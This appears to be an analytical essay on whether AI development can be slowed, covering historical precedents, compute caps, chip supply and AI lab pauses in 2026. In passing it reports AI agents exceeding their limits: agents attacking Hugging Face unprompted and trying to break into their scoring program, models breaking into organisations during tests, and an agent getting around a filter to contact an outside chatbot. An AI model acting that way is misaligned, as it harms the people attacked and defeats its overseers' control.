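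People who look for precedents can make the opposite mistake. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many need much more analysis. Some of his examples look weak. Engineers gave up nuclear-powered aircraft partly because the planes were expensive and missiles did the job better, and Teller's giant bomb would have done little that several smaller bombs couldn't. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* similarly lists three cases the group had investigated and about a dozen it had not. Nobody has started with a list of valuable technologies and checked how many of them societies refused.

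The word "decisive" causes another problem. When Barnett and colleagues discuss restraint, they narrow their general claim about invention to technologies with overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that they can then dismiss any refused technology as unimportant, with the refusal as their only evidence. This is partly why Drago calls Mechanize's position unfalsifiable.

This is a little harsh. Barnett and colleagues name two features, good substitutes and slow payoffs, that anyone can assess without knowing what people decided. In 1997 one could already work out that a cloned soldier would be a baby for some time. But they don't specify how slow is too slow, how good a substitute has to be, or how long a delay must last before it counts as refusal. A fair test would fix such points in advance, for instance:

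- **Advantage:** documents from before the decision estimate that the technology would add at least 1% a year to a country's income, or let it defeat a rival that lacks it.
- **Speed:** the same documents expect most of the gain within ten years.
- **Substitutes:** nothing else would provide half the benefit at the same cost.
- **Capability:** the country or company could have built it within ten years.
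- **Refusal:** it still hasn't done so thirty years later.

Choosing the numbers before looking at the results matters more than their exact values. Researchers would also need to say which refusals count. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes a case only if someone expected to gain a lot but held back out of concern for harm to others. That rule would exclude a government that refused to build superintelligence because it feared for its own survival. Grace thinks such a refusal would need no special explanation, since nobody is under economic pressure to build a machine they expect to ruin them. The difficulty is convincing people that superintelligence would ruin them.

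By these criteria, nuclear weapons were decisive for a country without a protector. The claim that every such country will build them looks wrong if Sweden counts as unprotected, but Barnett and colleagues need only the weaker claim that at least one country will, which is right, to say that efforts to prevent a technology will fail.

### Delay, limited spread and lasting refusal

Delay is common, even when it leads to large financial losses or many deaths. Strep A vaccines and nuclear power were both delayed for decades. AI Impacts finds that most of the global pauses it knows about have lasted around fifty years, and it acknowledges that this offers little help to people who want a thousand-year pause.

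Countries have also limited the spread of nuclear weapons, though never perfectly. It helped that the key material was scarce, that countries needed large plants to cheat, and that the strongest countries wanted to keep others out. Biological weapons require neither scarce material nor large plants, and the Soviet Union hid a huge programme to develop them.

Lasting refusal by the whole world is much rarer. Human cloning is the best example of the six, but its benefits are small and slow. None of the six cases shows everyone giving up a technology with quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable benefits. They therefore don't contradict Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, but very few cases test it. If history contained only three clear cases, and somebody went ahead in all of them, the true rate of refusal could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing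 no refusals in three cases (0.37³). With ten such cases, the limit would be 26%.

Nuclear weapons and encryption are the closest precedents for a technology with both military and commercial value. Nuclear weapons offered a large enough advantage that states were tempted to build them despite the danger, but private companies had no market for them. Encryption was useful to armies, banks and ordinary people, and the government's controls on it failed within a decade. Maas adds that countries have found it easier to abandon projects that were far from completion, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI has profitable uses at every stage and several competing owners, so in those respects it is closer to encryption. If it also needs scarce equipment and large, visible buildings, it is closer to nuclear weapons in that respect. But governments began to limit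 the spread of nuclear weapons only after somebody had built one, which might be too late for superintelligence.

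## Whether AI development can be slowed

AI development depends on a few companies, scarce chips and enormous buildings, and governments could control any of these. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. The researchers who can do this work move between those two firms and Google DeepMind, and the firms have adopted the same methods at about the same time. He adds that only the United States and China are in the race, whereas even North Korea built a nuclear bomb.

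Two is probably too low. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Borretti also thinks these companies have little political power to resist regulation. That is doubtful, since a political fund backed by investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million in 2025 to oppose strict AI rules. Even if he is wrong on both points, governments would have to restrain perhaps half a dozen companies in two countries, far fewer than the number of people who could copy an encryption program.

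### Chips and data centres

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. A frontier training run also needs a great many chips. Suppose it takes 10²⁷ operations and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The developer then needs

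10²⁷ / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 116,000 chips

At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, these chips would use about 230 megawatts, as much as 190,000 American homes. A building that uses this much power would be hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company.

This advantage shrinks as training requires less computation. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, the same result would take 4,300 chips and less than 9 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply.

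### What a cap on computation buys

A legal limit on computation has the same weakness. Suppose governments cap every training run at 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years a run at the cap achieves what once took

10²⁶ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations

That is more than five times what xAI used for Grok 4. A fixed cap therefore delays progress without stopping it.

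How long the delay lasts depends on what would have happened otherwise. Epoch has also estimated that the computation in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Taking 4.5, and assuming that efficiency triples as before, the two together give 13.5-fold growth a year without a cap and threefold growth with one. If governments set the cap at the size of today's largest run, progress that would have taken five years would take

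5 × ln 13.5 / ln 3 ≈ 11.8 years

so the cap would buy almost seven years. It might buy more, because researchers find efficient methods partly by running large experiments. It might buy less if AI systems took over that research and did it faster.

Governments could lower the cap each year to keep up with efficiency. But if they divided it by three every year, after ten years it would fall to 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, which a $2,000 graphics card could perform in about 200 days. Inspectors would then have to search homes as well as data centres. Efficiency probably can't triple every year for that long, since a model has to process a certain amount of data to learn anything, but nobody knows where the limit is.

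Anthropic has partly moved away from counting operations. In June it proposed rules that would apply only to large developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, The Decoder reports. That threshold determines who must follow the rules and doesn't cap computation, but it too would cover fewer capable systems each year. By November, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei preferred thresholds based on what a model can do. A qualified agency would block models above a threshold unless their developers had made matching improvements in safety. This addresses the efficiency problem, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained.

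### Followers and hidden work

Stopping the leading companies helps only until others catch up. If the leader is L months ahead and pauses for P months, it delays the frontier by at most the smaller of P and L, because after L months somebody else is in front. Going at half speed instead of stopping makes the lead last longer but doesn't change this limit.

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it, modify it and keep a copy, and no government can recall it afterwards.

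These lags may exaggerate what the followers could do alone. They can read the leaders' papers and hire their staff, and some train models on the output of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. If the leaders stopped, the followers might catch up and then advance more slowly. Anthropic wants to make it harder for followers to keep up. It has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, though the programmer Simon Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September Amodei repeated his January call for chip controls and also asked for stronger protection against the theft of models.

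Some developers might also break a limit in secret. They could split a training run among several smaller sites, but they would need at least as many chips in total, so inspectors who tracked chip sales might still notice. Better algorithms are much easier to hide. A company can also keep a finished model to itself, so AI could keep improving while outsiders saw no new products. Elon Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

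### February to August 2026

From 2023 Anthropic had a policy of pausing development if it couldn't make its models adequately safe. Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that it had dropped this pledge. Under its new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that believes its rivals will continue has some reason to adopt this rule, but if every company did, only one with a significant lead would pause.

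In July, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, without instructions to do so. They also tried to break into the program that was scoring them. Later that month, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

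The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. The signatories wanted tools that could slow AI if this ever became necessary, but did not ask for a pause (Fortune, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, and that the signatories accepted that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

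Two labs soon stopped part of their work anyway. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

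### Amodei's September plan

In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but on 12 September he published an essay asking for one, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do enormous damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

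He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei says some forms of the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

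The essay reverses only part of what he wrote in January. He says "pacing" doesn't mean halting training, and he defends his earlier opposition to a pause. He argues that developers would have had little use for extra time in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models show far more of what can go wrong, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument explains why he now wants to slow down better than it explains why he now thinks slowing down is possible. Rival companies and countries still had most of the reasons to continue that he gave in January.

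The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently delay a model on its own, but that doesn't slow anyone else's research.

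In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. New technologies tend to develop in whatever direction is profitable, and regulation can change which directions those are.

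### What the governments did

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Its suspicion is understandable, because the plan combines an offer to cooperate with tighter controls on chips.

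After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks about advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither country promised to limit what it builds. The channel could still help them build trust, and they would need something like it before they could negotiate limits.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast or how far the companies may develop AI. On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

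OpenAI had meanwhile stopped again after an agent in one of its training runs got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. It ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in its safeguards. About a week later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept to the tasks it was authorised to do. The training pause was the broadest of the year, but OpenAI has given few details. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, but they don't say how long it lasted.

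### The November proposals

In November Alexandr Wang, who has said that superintelligence "is arriving", asked the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams quotes a critical reply from the statistician Will Fithian, who co-wrote the re-analysis of METR's time horizons. Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. He suggested that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that a deal be negotiated with China.

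On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human ability. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. To measure models, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

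exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

On the measure Pachocki suggested, a model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight scores 8, and a better model scores lower. But Pachocki admits that scores are hard to compare between companies and that the measure doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also hasn't said where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

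The same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block dangerous models. Amodei also proposed limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work.

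The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast companies could otherwise go. If each generation of models takes T days to build and nobody can start on it without the previous one, a wait of w days slows progress by w/(T + w):

| Days to build a generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% slower | 43% slower |
| 30 | 32% slower | 75% slower |
| 5 | 74% slower | 95% slower |

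A short wait makes little difference now, but it would slow development a lot if AI could build its successor in days. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most four generations a year. This is presumably why Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, and a company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

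Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. Smaller research projects continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, although it had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as recently as 9 November. Diario TI says Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

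Companies adopted all of the year's main pauses voluntarily, and no outsider could have enforced them:

| Start | What stopped | For how long | What carried on | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: release-focused training of its latest models | Two weeks, slightly longer for the largest run | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra; rivals' work | None announced |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and some risky training | Several weeks | Its other training; rivals' work | None announced |
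| September | OpenAI: training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | Not disclosed | Rivals' work | None announced |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Sales of earlier models; rivals' work | None announced |
| November | Anthropic: main training of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller projects; Google's releases | Evaluators from METR |

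Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs haven't fully delivered the promised access, since they also want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that the proposed risk reports and tests would constrain a company determined to get around them. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut AI down, and that rules for frontier companies would let the incumbents keep newcomers out. Both criticisms could apply to the same law if it did little to constrain large companies and was expensive for small ones.

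### Proposals for a ban

Other people want to prohibit superintelligence altogether. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on developing superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

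Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar called for the ban again after Amodei's November essay. The Democrats had just won control of Congress, which improved the chances of some AI law, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. An American law also wouldn't bind China, so Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has proposed an international treaty.

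A reply to Miotti in Persuasion calls such proposals "unrealistic and ineffectual". Its author supports testing and approving powerful systems but thinks a ban would deprive humanity of help against other dangers, since an AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine. Like Kelly, he denies that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, and he says a computer that programs itself is just the latest step in a long history of making programming easier.

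The loss he describes would be real, but it would depend on what a ban covered. A ban on superintelligence could still let researchers use today's models and specialised tools such as AlphaFold. His comparison with programming languages is weak, because programming languages don't choose which experiments to run. His point about measurement is better, and it raises a problem for the law as well as for predictions of doom. A court can't enforce a ban on machines that "greatly exceed" people unless someone specifies a test, and a developer might pass the limit before anyone noticed. Legislators could ban large training runs instead, but they would have to keep lowering the size limit.

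Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz would like him to separate the two claims and say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined. If Amodei would still oppose it, he would be defending a choice to build powerful AI for reasons beyond China's behaviour.

### How long a company can afford to stop

The pauses of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of the rivalry argument, which holds that competition prevents any company from holding back at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused without a guarantee that anyone would join them. Amodei also changed his mind about slowing down within eight months, as he learned more about the risks. Forecasts that assume developers' intentions won't change can therefore go out of date quickly.

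But a short pause puts a company's lead at much less risk than a long one. A company that leads by three months may still be ahead after stopping for six weeks, but probably not after stopping for six months. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", and it may have been for a company in its position, but it was shorter than the few months that he says usually separate the American labs. The other delays of known length were shorter or lasted only several weeks. None of these delays shows what companies would do if stopping meant losing the lead.

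The same arithmetic applies to countries. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If all the American companies stopped together, China would catch up within about a year. To gain two years, the United States would have to hold China back with chip controls or persuade it to slow down as well. Chip controls might provide the extra time, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate.

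No law yet requires any company to stop, and the two governments with the most influence over AI have agreed only to talk. They could do more, because chips and data centres are still scarce enough to monitor. Until they do, each company that announces a pause decides how long it lasts. Anthropic must decide in January whether to extend its pause, and Google may have developed several more models by then.
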